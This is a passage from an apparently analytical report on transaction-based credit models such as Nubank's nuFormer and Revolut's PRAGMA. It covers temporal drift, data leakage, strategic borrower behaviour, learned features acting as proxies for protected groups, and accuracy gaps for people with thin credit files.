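Braithwaite and colleagues worried that nuFormer might memorise descriptions from particular months, so they tested it on the six months after its training period. Its advantage over the boosted trees stayed consistent throughout. This is good evidence that the learned features don't lose predictive power faster than the named ones over half a year. But the published chart shows only the difference between the two models' performance. If nuFormer had an AUC of 0.81 against 0.80 in the first month, and 0.75 against 0.74 in the sixth, the advantage would look steady while both models got much worse.

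Ostroukhov and colleagues chose 25 months of Revolut's data for training, from 2023 to 2025. They reasoned that older events reflect products and habits that no longer exist, while too short a period would leave out less common patterns. They don't report results for other periods, so readers can't tell how much the choice matters.

The team also tested the effect of late data, because Revolut's systems sometimes deliver a transaction after the model has scored the customer. They measured these delays, found the length that 99.9% of them stayed under, and deleted all events from a period of that length at the end of each customer's history. Neither credit measure fell by more than 0.9%, so the model can handle late data, but the test did not include changes in customer behaviour.

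Neither Nubank nor Revolut has shown that its model would remain reliable in a recession. Before a wave of layoffs, people who are about to lose their jobs have the same regular salaries and rent payments as people who will keep theirs. After the layoffs, customers with that same history are more likely to default. A six-month test can detect this change only if a similar shock happens during those months, and Revolut's 25 months of data include no global downturn like those of 2008 or 2020. Nubank was founded in 2013 and Revolut in 2015, so neither has its own records of the 2008 crisis.

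A lender with older data could train a model on transactions up to February 2020 and test it on the following year. This test would be imperfect because government support and payment holidays kept many people out of default. A better test would use customers whose employer closed or who live in a region with sudden job losses.

### Records that contain the future

A model can also perform well in a test on later months because of data leakage, which means that the training records contain information the lender could not have had on the scoring date. Tiwari removed the amount of the borrower's last payment from the LendingClub data, a case of leakage that was obvious from the column's name because nobody knows that amount when the loan begins.

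In Nubank's data, early repayments of buy-now-pay-later loans altered older records, which leaked later information into training examples. Suppose a customer bought a phone in March, Nubank scored them on 1 April, and they paid off the phone early in May. If the repayment changed the date on the March record, a training example for 1 April would contain information from May. People who repay early rarely default, so the network could learn to treat the changed date as a sign of safety, even though the change would not yet exist when Nubank scored a live customer.

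Testing the model on a later period doesn't guard against this problem if the later records contain the same altered dates, because the model can use them there as well. Nubank found the problem by automatically comparing current records with saved copies of earlier versions. A lender that keeps only the latest version of each transaction can't run this check.

### Customers who respond to the score

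People who know that a lender will score them may change their behaviour. *Performative Prediction* (2020) models this as a choice. A customer whose true record is x presents the record x′ that gives the largest value of

u(x′) − c(x′, x)

where u is what the resulting score is worth to the customer and c is the cost of changing x into x′. The paper's simulation leaves the customer's actual tendency to default unchanged.

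For example, a cardholder who uses 85% of their limit might repay enough to bring that down to 20% just before the lender checks, then borrow the money again a week later. On the scorecard shown earlier, this adds 31 points and almost triples the estimated odds of repayment. If many people do this, the 10–30% band will include many heavy borrowers. When the lender refits the scorecard, that band will be worth fewer points, which lowers the scores of people who have always used 20% of their limit.

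Changing a record is also easier for some customers than for others. A customer with savings can pay down a card for a week, but one without can't, even if both would repay the loan. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) uses 301,536 credit scores to examine how such responses affect Black and white Americans differently.

*Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (2025) points out that the prospect of a good score may also lead people to become more creditworthy, for example by paying off a debt permanently. On the scoring date, this can look the same as the one-week repayment.

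The lender's decision can also change whether a customer defaults. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a bank that charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default than the model estimated. The survey suggests predicting default separately for each interest rate, but presents changes in customers' own behaviour as harder to deal with.

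Transaction models can be harder to trick because customers don't know which patterns count. But some tricks take almost no effort. A person could send themselves a monthly transfer described as "salary", or move their gambling to a card from another bank. A refusal notice that names "short-term loans" helps honest customers improve, but it also lets others learn what to hide.

There is little evidence on how often borrowers do any of this. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (2024) uses real public credit records, the same ones as *Performative Prediction*, but simulates how borrowers react. A lender cannot use either paper to estimate how many of its customers would react this way.

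### Reasons and group gaps that move

The reasons given for a refusal can change over time even if the model and the applicant's record don't. In the earlier example from Sudjianto and Burakov, an applicant used 53% of their credit, compared with an average of 27% among similar approved applicants. If that average rose to 45% the next year, the same applicant would be 8 points above it instead of 26, and high credit use might no longer appear on the notice.

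John retrained a model every year from 2015 to 2024 on lending data with simulated recession conditions and tracked the importance of each feature. The rank correlation between consecutive years' feature rankings ranged from 0.758 to 0.912, so about 4% to 12% of feature pairs swapped places from one year to the next. Income and employment mattered more in the downturn, and credit scores mattered less. Tiwari found almost no change in the LendingClub data, with a rank correlation of 0.996 between 2017 and 2018, but compared only those two years and used one fixed model and a different measure of correlation. Both studies ranked features across all customers, so the reasons behind an individual's score could have changed much more.

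John's gaps between racial groups also changed. The difference in the rate of positive predictions ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03, and the difference in the share of one outcome class that the model identified correctly ranged from 0.01 to 0.08. Both changed most in the simulated recession of 2020 and 2021. These small gaps are weak evidence of fairness, because the model used a cutoff of 50% and its low F1 scores imply that it flagged only about one defaulter in 20. If nearly everyone passes, approval rates will be similar in every group, regardless of how the model ranks people near a realistic cutoff.

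A gap in approval rates can appear between groups even when the model stays the same. Suppose a lender approves 90% of people who would repay and 40% of people who would default in each of two groups. If 10% of each group would default, the lender approves 85% of each. If the default rate in one group then rises to 30%, its approval rate falls to 75% (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40%). *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves more generally that equal approval rates can break down when default rates change, while equal error rates persist as long as the distribution of features among defaulters and among repayers in each group stays the same. A recession could easily break that condition, because it changes who defaults.

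*FairSense* (2025) describes a feedback loop that widens gaps between groups. A model that relies on credit scores refuses more people in a group with lower average scores, and the refusals lower that group's later scores. Approval rates that are equal when a model launches could therefore become unequal. In property valuation, *Fairness Drift* (2026) found that disparities change when the system's values stay fixed but prices rise faster in some areas than in others, which makes the direction of the change predictable. Wages that rise faster for one group than another might similarly affect a credit model with fixed income bands, but this would need its own test.

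Lenders can set alarms for such gaps. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested an alarm on 21 combinations of models and public data sets under a simulated shift. The alarm never went off for the LendingClub models. However, the simulation scaled each shift to the size of the model's fairness correction, so the result is better evidence about the alarm than about lending. All the credit data in these studies had named features. Nobody appears to have published figures on how group gaps or refusal reasons change over time for a transaction model.

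### Recalibrating, retraining or falling back

The simplest way to recalibrate a model is to add one constant to everyone's log-odds, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If only the default rate has changed, from p to q, the right constant is

ln[q / (1 − q)] − ln[p / (1 − p)]

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on LendingClub loans from 2013, when 15.6% of borrowers defaulted, and tested them on loans from 2016, when 23.3% did. The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, but their probabilities were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Adding a constant to the log-odds of each prediction cut that error to between 0.5 and 3 points. For these default rates the constant is about 0.50, which raises a predicted risk of 10% to 15.4%. Retraining on 2016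 loans would have raised AUC by only about 0.013.

Some of the apparent rise in defaults may not be real. The public data leave out loans that borrowers were still repaying, so a 2016 loan that defaulted early is included, but a healthy loan of the same age may not be. Shoeibi and colleagues could not determine how much this matters. They also checked their tests by deliberately changing some outcomes. The tests responded clearly only to the strongest setting, which changed 9.2% of outcomes, so the tests could have missed a smaller change in the relation between features and outcomes.

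*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared four policies on loans from 2010 to 2018, starting with a model trained on earlier loans.

| Policy | Updates during the test | Average AUC | Average error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | None | 0.608 | 3.5 points |
| Recalibrate every year | 9 recalibrations | 0.608 | 2.6 points |
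| Retrain every year | 9 retrainings | 0.661 | 2.5 points |
| Update when drift is large | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 0.641 | 3.2 points |

Retraining helped far more here than Shoeibi and colleagues' results suggest. The original model was much older by the end and had learned from less than three years of loans, so retraining gave it both more and newer data. Updating only when drift was large kept over half of the gain with a single retraining. This policy also had the steadiest results from year to year, but the uncertainty ranges for the four policies overlap.

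Two features of the test favour frequent or well-timed updates. Rahman and Tabassum chose the drift thresholds after seeing how different ones performed over the same nine years, which a lender can't do in advance. They also updated each year's model with the previous year's outcomes. Many loans last several years, so a lender would have had to work with older or incomplete information.

Waiting for defaults delays an update to a transaction model more than computing time does. Defaults take six months to appear, while one full training run at Nubank takes seven days on eight graphics processors. The lender then has to validate the new version and check that its refusal notices are still accurate. A lender can shorten the process by keeping the network fixed and refitting only the final formula, but this won't help if the network no longer detects the relevant transactions.

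The best response depends on what has changed. If the default rate has changed, the lender should recalibrate the model. If the relation between the features and default has changed, the lender should retrain the model once enough new outcomes are available. If a bank has changed its transaction format, the lender should repair the data first, because retraining on faulty records would build the fault into the model.

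The lender can fall back on a simpler model with named features while it repairs the data or waits for outcomes. Named features alone did only slightly worse in Nubank's smaller tests, so such a model may perform nearly as well in normal times. It would still be vulnerable in a recession, since the relation between named features and default can change too, but it would keep working when a transaction feed breaks if it did not depend on that feed. The lender has to keep the fallback model validated and its inputs up to date. Deleting hand-built features that the network has made redundant saves work, but it may remove inputs the fallback model needs.

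## How learned features can stand in for race, sex or age

A lender that never asks for an applicant's sex may still treat men and women differently if something else in the file reveals it. An input or learned feature that carries information about a protected characteristic is a proxy for it. A postcode is a familiar example, because people of different races often live in different areas. A learned feature can become a proxy without anyone choosing it, and it has no name to show what it represents.

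People who call a learned feature a proxy may mean that the feature contains information about a group, that the default model uses this information, or that using it widens a gap between groups. Each claim needs its own evidence. Suppose a network returns two numbers for each customer, where z₁ equals the number of recent late payments and z₂ is 1 for everyone in group B and 0 for everyone in group A. Group A averages 0.2 late payments per person, and group B averages 0.4.

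| Formula for default risk | Average risk, group A | Average risk, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% + 10% × z₁ | 7% | 9% | 2 points |
| 5% + 10% × z₁ + 2% × z₂ | 7% | 11% | 4 points |
| 5% + 10% × z₁ − 1% × z₂ | 7% | 8% | 1 point |

The list reveals group membership perfectly in all three cases. The top formula does not use that information, and its gap comes entirely from late payments. The other two formulas do use it, which doubles the gap in the middle formula and halves it in the bottom one. Training could produce the bottom formula if members of group B often receive their wages late and so miss due dates but still repay their loans.

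### Predicting age and sex from card payments

Most of the evidence that learned features contain group information comes from researchers who were testing how well a network's features describe customers, rather than looking for proxies. They did this by checking how well the features predicted age and sex.

Babaev, Kireev and colleagues (2020), in *Event sequence metric learning*, introduced a training method now known as CoLES. The team, mostly from the Russian bank Sber, cut each customer's card history into pieces and had a network turn each piece into a list of numbers. If d is the distance between two lists, a common form of the penalty is

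d² for two pieces of the same customer's history

(0.5 − d)² for pieces from two different customers, or zero if d is more than 0.5

The network therefore learns to place a customer's spring purchases near the same customer's autumn purchases and away from everyone else's. It can do this only by detecting what stays the same about a person, and age group and sex usually stay the same over a year or two. *Learning Transactions Representations for Information Management in Banks* (2024) similarly says that CoLES encourages a network to describe the customer as a whole instead of their situation at one moment.

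The network had no data on age or sex during this training. Babaev and colleagues then gave its lists to boosted trees, which put 63.9% of people in the correct age group out of four. *Uniting contrastive and generative learning for event sequences models* (2024) reports that the groups are equal in size, so guessing would get about 25% right. For sex, the trees reached an AUC of 0.872, which means they ranked a random man and a random woman in the right order 87% of the time. The age records held only the date, amount and type of each purchase, and the sex records were almost as sparse.

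Hand-built features can also reveal age and sex. With nearly 1,000 of them from the same records, the trees reached 62.6% for age and 0.875 for sex. A lender with many named spending summaries already has this information, though it can examine the summaries one at a time.

Learned features provide only limited privacy. Babaev and colleagues argue that they protect privacy because nobody can reconstruct the exact transactions from them, but their own results show that a bank could delete every transaction and still infer most customers' sex from the features.

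Nubank and Revolut train their networks by predicting missing or future tokens, so results for CoLES may not apply to them. *HT-Transformer* (Karpukhin and Savchenko, 2025) compares several training methods. The paper's own model adds a special token that collects information about the whole history while the network learns to predict the next event. The table also includes a recurrent network, which processes events one at a time and updates a running summary.

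| Training method | Age group, accuracy | Default, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CoLES, recurrent network | 62.4% | 0.793 |
| Next event, recurrent network | 60.1% | 0.798 |
| Next event, ordinary transformer | 56.2% | 0.786 |
| HT-Transformer | 60.1% | 0.804 |

The ordinary transformer, which is the closest to Nubank's first round of training, produced the lists that revealed the least about age. Even so, predictions of age group based on them were right more than twice as often as guesses would be. The lists that revealed the most about age were not the best at predicting default, so a lender may be able to choose a method that reveals less without losing accuracy. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the age and default results come from different sets of customers.

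When Karpukhin and Savchenko then tuned HT-Transformer to predict age, accuracy rose to 64.3%. A lender would instead tune the network to predict default, which might strengthen or weaken the traces of age. These tests don't show which would happen.

American bank records also reveal more than age and sex. *Fusing Multifaceted Transaction Data for User Modeling and Demographic Prediction* (Resheff and Shahar, 2018) used the transactions of 682,799 customers of a US personal finance program. The figures are percentages of people classified correctly.

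| Characteristic | Always guessing the commonest answer | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 68.0 | 82.1 | 86.2 |
| Marital status | 45.5 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| Children in the household | 50.1 | 62.3 | 65.8 |
| Housing situation | 42.8 | 70.1 | 73.2 |
| Education | 68.6 | 67.0 | 69.2 |

US credit law protects marital status as well as sex. The network had merchant names, purchase categories, and the number and type of each person's accounts. It averaged over the transactions and so ignored their order, but what people bought and where was enough for its predictions. The logistic regression did nearly as well, which again suggests the information is easy to find in the records. However, Resheff and Shahar trained both models to predict these characteristics, so their results show what a network could learn from bank records, not what it does learn when trained to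 predict default.

### Text, app use and time of day

Newer transaction models use far more data than the date, purchase type and amount. Nubank's model processes payment descriptions, which can name a mosque, a maternity shop or a pensioners' club. Revolut's PRAGMA model also processes text, along with how customers move through the app, messages from the company and the hour of each event. How people use an app may well vary with age.

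Ostroukhov and colleagues report that Revolut anonymised the records but otherwise left the event streams unfiltered, so that the model would capture their full variety. Anonymised records can still include the names of shops, which may hint at a customer's age. That information may be harmless when the app recommends a product, but PRAGMA's credit task starts from the same trained network as its product recommendations, so it may start with the same information about age.

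None of these studies predicts race. Outside mortgage lending, American lenders are generally not allowed to ask about race, so analysts often infer it from surnames and addresses. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues found that this method makes large errors for Black Americans. In small business lending, the errors made racial gaps in approval rates look 43% smaller than they were. A test of whether learned features reveal race would have the same errors if it used race inferred this way. It might also detect only that the features reveal where people live.

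### Does a flexible model infer race?

Training a model only to predict default favors the use of group information if it improves predictions beyond what the other inputs allow. Mortgages are best for testing this because American mortgage lenders record race. In the mortgage study described earlier, Fuster and colleagues linked those records to credit scores, loan terms and repayments for loans made between 2009 and 2013. Their traditional model was a logistic regression, and their machine-learning model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

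A flexible model can change the gap between groups in two ways. As described earlier, it can fit a curved relation between an input and default, which affects the gap when one group has more people at the steep end of the curve. It can also infer group membership from permitted inputs, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation.

Suppose 10% of borrowers in group B and 4% in group A default, regardless of income. Among 400 borrowers, group B makes up half of the 100 people with low incomes, half of the 100 with high incomes, and 20 of the 200 in the middle. A straight line fitted to these data is flat because risk is equally high at both ends, so it predicts the average risk of 5.8% for everyone. A more flexible formula predicts 7% for low and high earners and 4.6% for the rest, which averages 6.6% for group B and 5.5% for group A. Income has become a proxy for group membership even though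 it does not affect default. The flexible formula also overstates the risk of high earners in group A, predicting 7% when only 4% of them default.

Fuster and colleagues conclude that the forest's improvement came mostly from better use of the permitted inputs rather than from triangulation. If triangulation were the main source, adding race to the traditional model should have closed most of the gap, but it supplied only 6.3% of the forest's gain in AUC. Letting race also change the effect of the other inputs supplied another 2.0%, and the remaining 91.7% required the forest's flexibility.

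The result is less clear for average precision, where the same two steps accounted for 31.5% of the gain. This measure depends heavily on the people ranked riskiest, so inferring race may matter more for them. All these figures describe accuracy across the whole sample, in which Black and Hispanic borrowers are a minority, so a change that barely affects the average could still be large for those borrowers.

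The forest's effect on racial gaps depended on the outcome measured. The table shows results from the study's simulated market, with interest rates in percentage points above or below the average.

| | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, white non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| Approved, Black | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| Interest rate, white non-Hispanic | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| Interest rate, Black | +0.022 | +0.060 |

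The gap in approvals shrank from 12.6 to 11.8 points, but the gap in interest rates grew from 0.105 to 0.150 points. On a $200,000 loan, that raises the difference in yearly interest from about $210 to $300. Measuring only approvals would have made the new model look slightly fairer.

The random forest and the logistic regression had the same inputs, including income, credit score, loan size, loan purpose and state. The forest distinguished Black and Hispanic borrowers from others with an AUC of 0.753, barely better than the logistic regression's 0.748. Adding merchant names might raise the AUC considerably, which would make triangulation easier.

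A model's greater ability to infer race from other features would matter less if race added little to the prediction of default. In the mortgage data, adding each borrower's race to the random forest raised its AUC for default only from 0.8634 to 0.8641. But those borrowers had credit scores and detailed loan records. A lender with only three months of bank transactions has less information about each person, so it might find group membership more useful.

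A lender could run the same test on a transaction model by adding sex or race to its old model with named features and measuring how much of the gain from learned features this reproduced. Nubank's gain was 1.25% in AUC, so if adding sex produced a gain of 0.1%, inferring sex could explain only a small part of the improvement. No lender appears to have published such a test, which would require data on sex or race that many lenders don't hold.

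### Why deleting an input does not delete the information

The usual precaution is to remove the protected field and any input that looks like a substitute for it. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the law professor Talia Gillis argues that relying on this precaution creates a false hope that an algorithm cannot discriminate if it lacks certain inputs.

Weak clues about a customer's sex add up quickly. Suppose half of all customers are women and three unrelated spending habits are each three times as common among women as among men. The odds that a customer with all three habits is a woman are 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If the lender deletes one of the habits, the odds are still 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. Bank records contain hundreds of such habits, so a lender would have to delete much of the data to hide a customer's sex.

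Deleting a named feature achieves even less when a network also processes the raw records. Nubank lost no accuracy when it dropped most of the hand-built features that duplicated what its transformer had learned. Similarly, if a lender deletes a suspect feature, such as spending on children's clothes, the network may have already computed something equivalent.

In the slide presentation *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing*, Gillis (2023) demonstrates the problem with a simulated lender that learns from 2,000 past customers and then sets prices for 2,000 new ones. The simulation uses real Boston mortgage applications with simulated defaults. To create the defaults, Gillis modelled which applications lenders had rejected, then scaled the results to match published default rates. The defaults may therefore reflect the judgement of past loan officers, including any prejudice, so the simulation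 demonstrates the mechanism well but is a poor guide to the size of its effect.

Removing inputs can also do harm. Gillis argues that gaps between groups may grow when a lender excludes a protected characteristic. In the bottom formula of the first table, removing z₂ widens the gap from 1 point back to 2. Gillis also warns that limiting lenders to a short list of approved inputs would greatly reduce accuracy and entrench existing disadvantages, because the traditional inputs are biased too. For example, a woman's income may be low because of discrimination at work, and a credit file may omit loans that a person repaid to lenders who don't report to the bureaus.

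A model can disadvantage a group without any information about who belongs to it. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) measured the smallest feasible change that would have won approval for each rejected mortgage applicant. One applicant might need an extra $200 of income, for instance, and another $400. Rejected women were further from approval than rejected men, even when the models met standard fairness tests. Ordinary financial inputs can produce this kind of gap, so a search for proxies might not find its cause.

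### Probes and attempts to remove group information

If a lender can't remove information about race, sex or age by deleting a column, it can try to find and remove that information within the list of learned features. It starts with a probe, a second model trained to predict the group from those features. The boosted trees that predicted sex from Sber's lists were in effect a probe.

A successful probe is strong evidence that the information is there, but the information may be there even if a probe fails to find it. Suppose every woman's list is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and every man's is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with all four lists equally common. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Fitted by logistic regression, it would put every customer's chance of being a woman at 50%. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a neural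 network or boosted trees could easily learn that rule.

One method of removal, null-space projection, uses the probe's own weights. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, each list z becomes

z′ = z − (w · z) w

where w · z multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. The new list has nothing left in the direction that the probe used. The developer then trains another probe and repeats the process until probes fail.

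Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that using a probe to remove a concept from learned features can make a fair model unfair. Suppose a borrower is represented by two numbers, the first describing repayment habits and the second describing sex, and the model that predicts default uses only the first. Women in the training data repay more reliably, so the probe for sex relies partly on repayment habits. Its direction is (0.6, 0.8) when it should be (0, 1).

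| | Original list | List after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | (0.5, 1) | (−0.16, 0.12) |
| Man | (0.5, −1) | (0.8, −0.6) |

These two customers have equally good repayment habits, and the model scored them equally before the removal. It now rates the man much higher. Refitting the default model can't fix this, because the second number is now always −0.75 times the first, so only a mixture of repayment habits and sex remains. Another round of removal would leave (0, 0) for everyone.

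According to Kumar and colleagues, a probe can go wrong in this way even when the group information alone would let it classify everyone correctly. In experiments on three text datasets and one artificial dataset, projection destroyed more useful information as the link between the group and the main task grew stronger, and eventually the main model did no better than random guessing.

Adversarial removal trains the network and the probe against each other. The network has to predict default well while making the probe fail. But the probe's accuracy can drop to 50% while the network still uses sex, because the network has only learned to make that particular probe fail. On most of the data sets they tested, Kumar and colleagues found about as much group information after adversarial training as after ordinary training.

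Their proofs assume a frozen network and linear models, and none of the experiments used financial records. However, the problem arises when the group is correlated with the outcome, which is common in lending. In the mortgage data of Fuster and colleagues, for example, default rates differed between racial groups. No study appears to have measured how much accuracy a transaction model would lose from removal. A lender that tries removal should compare default predictions and decisions for each group before and after, because a failed probe does not show that the information is gone or that the gaps between groups have narrowed.

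### Could richer data replace crude proxies?

The best argument for learned features is that lenders with little information about individuals judge them by crude categories. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 10%. If it knows only that residents of one postcode default at a rate of 12%, it refuses all of them. Bank records might show that 70 of every 100 residents have steady incomes and a risk of 6%, while the other 30 have a risk of 26%. The lender could then accept the 70. If most residents belong to an ethnic minority, that group's approval rate would rise, even if the learned features revealed everyone's ethnicity.

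Gillis sees this as the promise of algorithmic lending and cites a 2019 FinRegLab study in which cash-flow data predicted default consistently across demographic groups. The study supports using bank account data in general, but it doesn't show that learned features are better than named summaries of the same accounts. People with few recorded transactions may benefit less.

Lenders have kept the older inputs while adding behavioural data. Nubank kept its credit bureau scores, and PRAGMA still takes the customer's service region as an input. Transactions can also reveal where a person lives, through the names of local shops and bus companies. A lender could test the argument that richer data reduce the role of location by comparing customers from different areas who have similar incomes, debts and repayment records. The argument would hold for that lender if these customers' predicted risks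 were closer together under the new model than under the old one, and the new model's predictions matched actual defaults in each area.

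## Unequal accuracy for people with short or noisy records

A credit model can also disadvantage a group simply because the group's records contain less information about who will repay. The records may be thin, as with a recent immigrant who has one credit card, or noisy, as with a worker with irregular wages who often pays bills late but always pays them.

Suppose two groups are equally creditworthy. A lender that knew everything about them would give both an average score of 600, with a standard deviation of 40 points, and both would default at the same rate. But the lender has only their files, and each file misses the true score by a random error. This error has a standard deviation of 20 points in group A and 80 points in group B. If a file points to a score of s, the lender's best estimate of the true score is

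600 + w (s − 600), where w = 40² / (40² + error²)

and "error" is the standard deviation of the error.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the file (w) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Best estimate if the file points to 660 | 648 | 612 |
| Approved with a cutoff of 620 | 29% | 13% |
| Approved with a cutoff of 580 | 71% | 87% |

With a cutoff of 620, the lender accepts a group A applicant whose file indicates a score of 660 but refuses a group B applicant whose file indicates the same score. On average this is the right decision, because most group B files that look this good belong to people with lower true scores. But group B's good borrowers have no way to distinguish themselves. With perfect information, the lender would approve 31% of each group.

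Noise has the opposite effect when the cutoff is below the average. At 580, the uncertainty pulls weak borrowers' scores up, so group B gets more loans than group A and more of them default. Both effects happen even if the lender doesn't know anyone's group, because a model trained on past loans will give less weight to short files in any group.

If lenders sent uncertain cases to staff instead of deciding them automatically, they would flag one group more often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines whether that would be unlawful discrimination.

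### How much less accurate credit scores are for some groups

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to property records, mortgage lenders and a marketing database. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses. They then tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had ranked people who applied for mortgages between 2009 and 2016.

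Because refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, Blattner and Nelson counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years of applying.

| Applicants | AUC | Pairs ranked in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Non-minority | 0.863 | 13.7% |
| Minority | 0.805 | 19.5% |
| Higher income | 0.868 | 13.2% |
| Lowest-income quarter | 0.787 | 21.3% |

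Default on other debts is a rough substitute for mortgage default. Among approved applicants, only 42% of those who defaulted on other debts also fell behind on their mortgage, and about two-thirds of those who fell behind on their mortgage had not defaulted on other debts. The gaps in the table therefore describe consumer debt in general better than mortgages.

A group can also have a lower AUC because its members have similar risks, even if its files are no noisier. If everyone in a group had nearly the same risk, even perfect information would rank them little better than chance. Blattner and Nelson used a statistical model of mortgage lending to separate the two explanations. The typical error in the credit score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, but only about 1.2 times as large for low-income applicants as for those with higher incomes. Low-income applicants'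 true risks also varied much less, which probably explains part of their low AUC.

Blattner and Nelson then simulated what would happen if the scores of both disadvantaged groups became as precise as everyone else's.

| | Approved now | Approved with equal precision | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 37.4% | 45.4% | 54.5% |
| Low-income applicants | 35.7% | 36.5% | 53.5% |

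The racial gap in approvals roughly halves, but the income gap hardly changes. For low-income applicants, the rate of mistaken approvals fell from 9.9% to 5.5%, while the rate of mistaken refusals rose from 6.2% to 8.6%. Better information would mainly have prevented loans they were unlikely to repay. The low-income estimates are less certain than the racial ones because they rely on weaker data.

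### Is the problem in the model or the data?

A model might be less accurate for a minority because it mostly fits the majority's patterns. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 named features from credit reports. They tried a separate model for each group, then a single model that gave both groups equal weight. Neither narrowed the accuracy gap more than trivially.

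Differences in the files explained much more. Among people with only one or two credit accounts, the VantageScore had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.85 among people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have just one or two. A serious past default also made people harder to rank, and minority applicants had more such defaults. When Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine types, differences in the mix of types accounted for 46% of the racial gap and 53% of the income gap.

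The rest of the gap was between people with the same type of file, especially those who had never defaulted. Adding payday loan records did not reduce it. One possible explanation is that some lenders don't report missed payments to the bureaus. Another is that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict. If the second explanation is right, longer records may not help much, because they still wouldn't include future job losses.

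Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained a model combining a neural network with boosted trees on 79 named features from credit reports, and compared it with a conventional score. The table compares their results with Blattner and Nelson's.

| | AUC, minority | AUC, others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blattner and Nelson: VantageScore | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.055 |
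| Blattner and Nelson: boosted trees | 0.840 | 0.887 | 0.047 |
| Blattner and Nelson: separate trees for each group | 0.839 | 0.887 | 0.048 |
| Albanesi and Vamossy: conventional score | 0.802 | 0.864 | 0.062 |
| Albanesi and Vamossy: combined model | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.029 |

(The VantageScore figures are lower than those above because they come from a smaller test sample.)

In both Blattner and Nelson's study and Albanesi and Vamossy's, the newer model is more accurate for minority borrowers than the old score was for everyone else, but an accuracy gap between the groups remains. Albanesi and Vamossy present their findings as contrary to Blattner and Nelson's, and the studies do disagree about how much the gap shrinks, but they measured different people. Blattner and Nelson looked at mortgage applicants and classified each person individually. Albanesi and Vamossy looked at everyone with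 a credit report and counted people as minority if they lived in a postal area where most residents were Black or Hispanic. When they switched to mortgage borrowers whose race was on record, their model ranked Black and Hispanic borrowers about one percentile lower than the conventional score did.

A model can also misjudge a whole group in one direction. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans from an American online platform. The platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs. Their model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women, which suggests that the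 platform charged women too much and Black borrowers too little.

Weak information could produce both errors. A model without data on race or sex pulls each person's estimated risk towards the average for everyone with similar files. That helps a group that defaults more often than its files suggest and hurts one that defaults less often. Including race and sex in the model corrected the errors, but a lender that did this would break fair lending law.

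### Who gains when history becomes the main input

All of these studies used named features. A transaction model may widen differences in accuracy because it gets most of its information from the customer's history. Some of the customers that Nubank's nuFormer scores have no transactions. The transformer can't tell these customers apart, so their scores depend on the named features. Revolut left users with no events out of PRAGMA's training data, so giving such users more weight in training can't help.

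The fewer events PRAGMA has for a customer, the more its prediction must depend on profile facts such as service region. New customers may therefore be judged by the crude categories that richer data should replace.

Customers who make few transactions can still benefit. Someone who makes ten payments a month takes about 15 months to reach nuFormer's limit of 146 transactions, so the model's input covers more than a year of salary and rent, a much longer period than for a frequent card user. The people most likely to lose out are those who have just opened an account, pay mostly in cash or keep their main account at another bank.

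People with short credit histories can lose access to loans even if their predicted risk stays the same. Suppose 100 applicants with short histories each have an estimated risk of 7%, and 100 with long histories each have 8%. A lender with money for 100 loans chooses the short-history group. Using a transaction model, the lender then finds that 60 of the long-history applicants have a risk of 4% and the other 40 have 14%. The lender now accepts those 60 and only 40 people with short histories.

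If the lender can instead fund everyone below 10%, all the short-history applicants keep their loans, and only the 40 risky long-history applicants lose theirs. The lender would see both effects if it also grouped customers by number of transactions in the before-and-after comparison suggested earlier for demographic groups.

### People whom bureau scores miss

Bank records could also widen access to credit. A person who has never borrowed may have no credit score, but their bank account may show two years of regular wages, rent payments and savings. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a FinRegLab study (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), cites official estimates that about 32 million American adults had no credit score in 2020. About 69 million had no credit file or one with at most two accounts.

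Zhao and Cochran built models from credit bureau data, with and without bank account data, and tested them on borrowers who opened credit accounts in 2018 and 2019. The approval rates come from a simulated lender that refuses anyone with a default risk above 3%.

| Model | AUC | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, bureau data | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression, bureau and bank data | 0.868 | 65.7% |
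| Boosted trees, bureau data | 0.883 | 67.7% |
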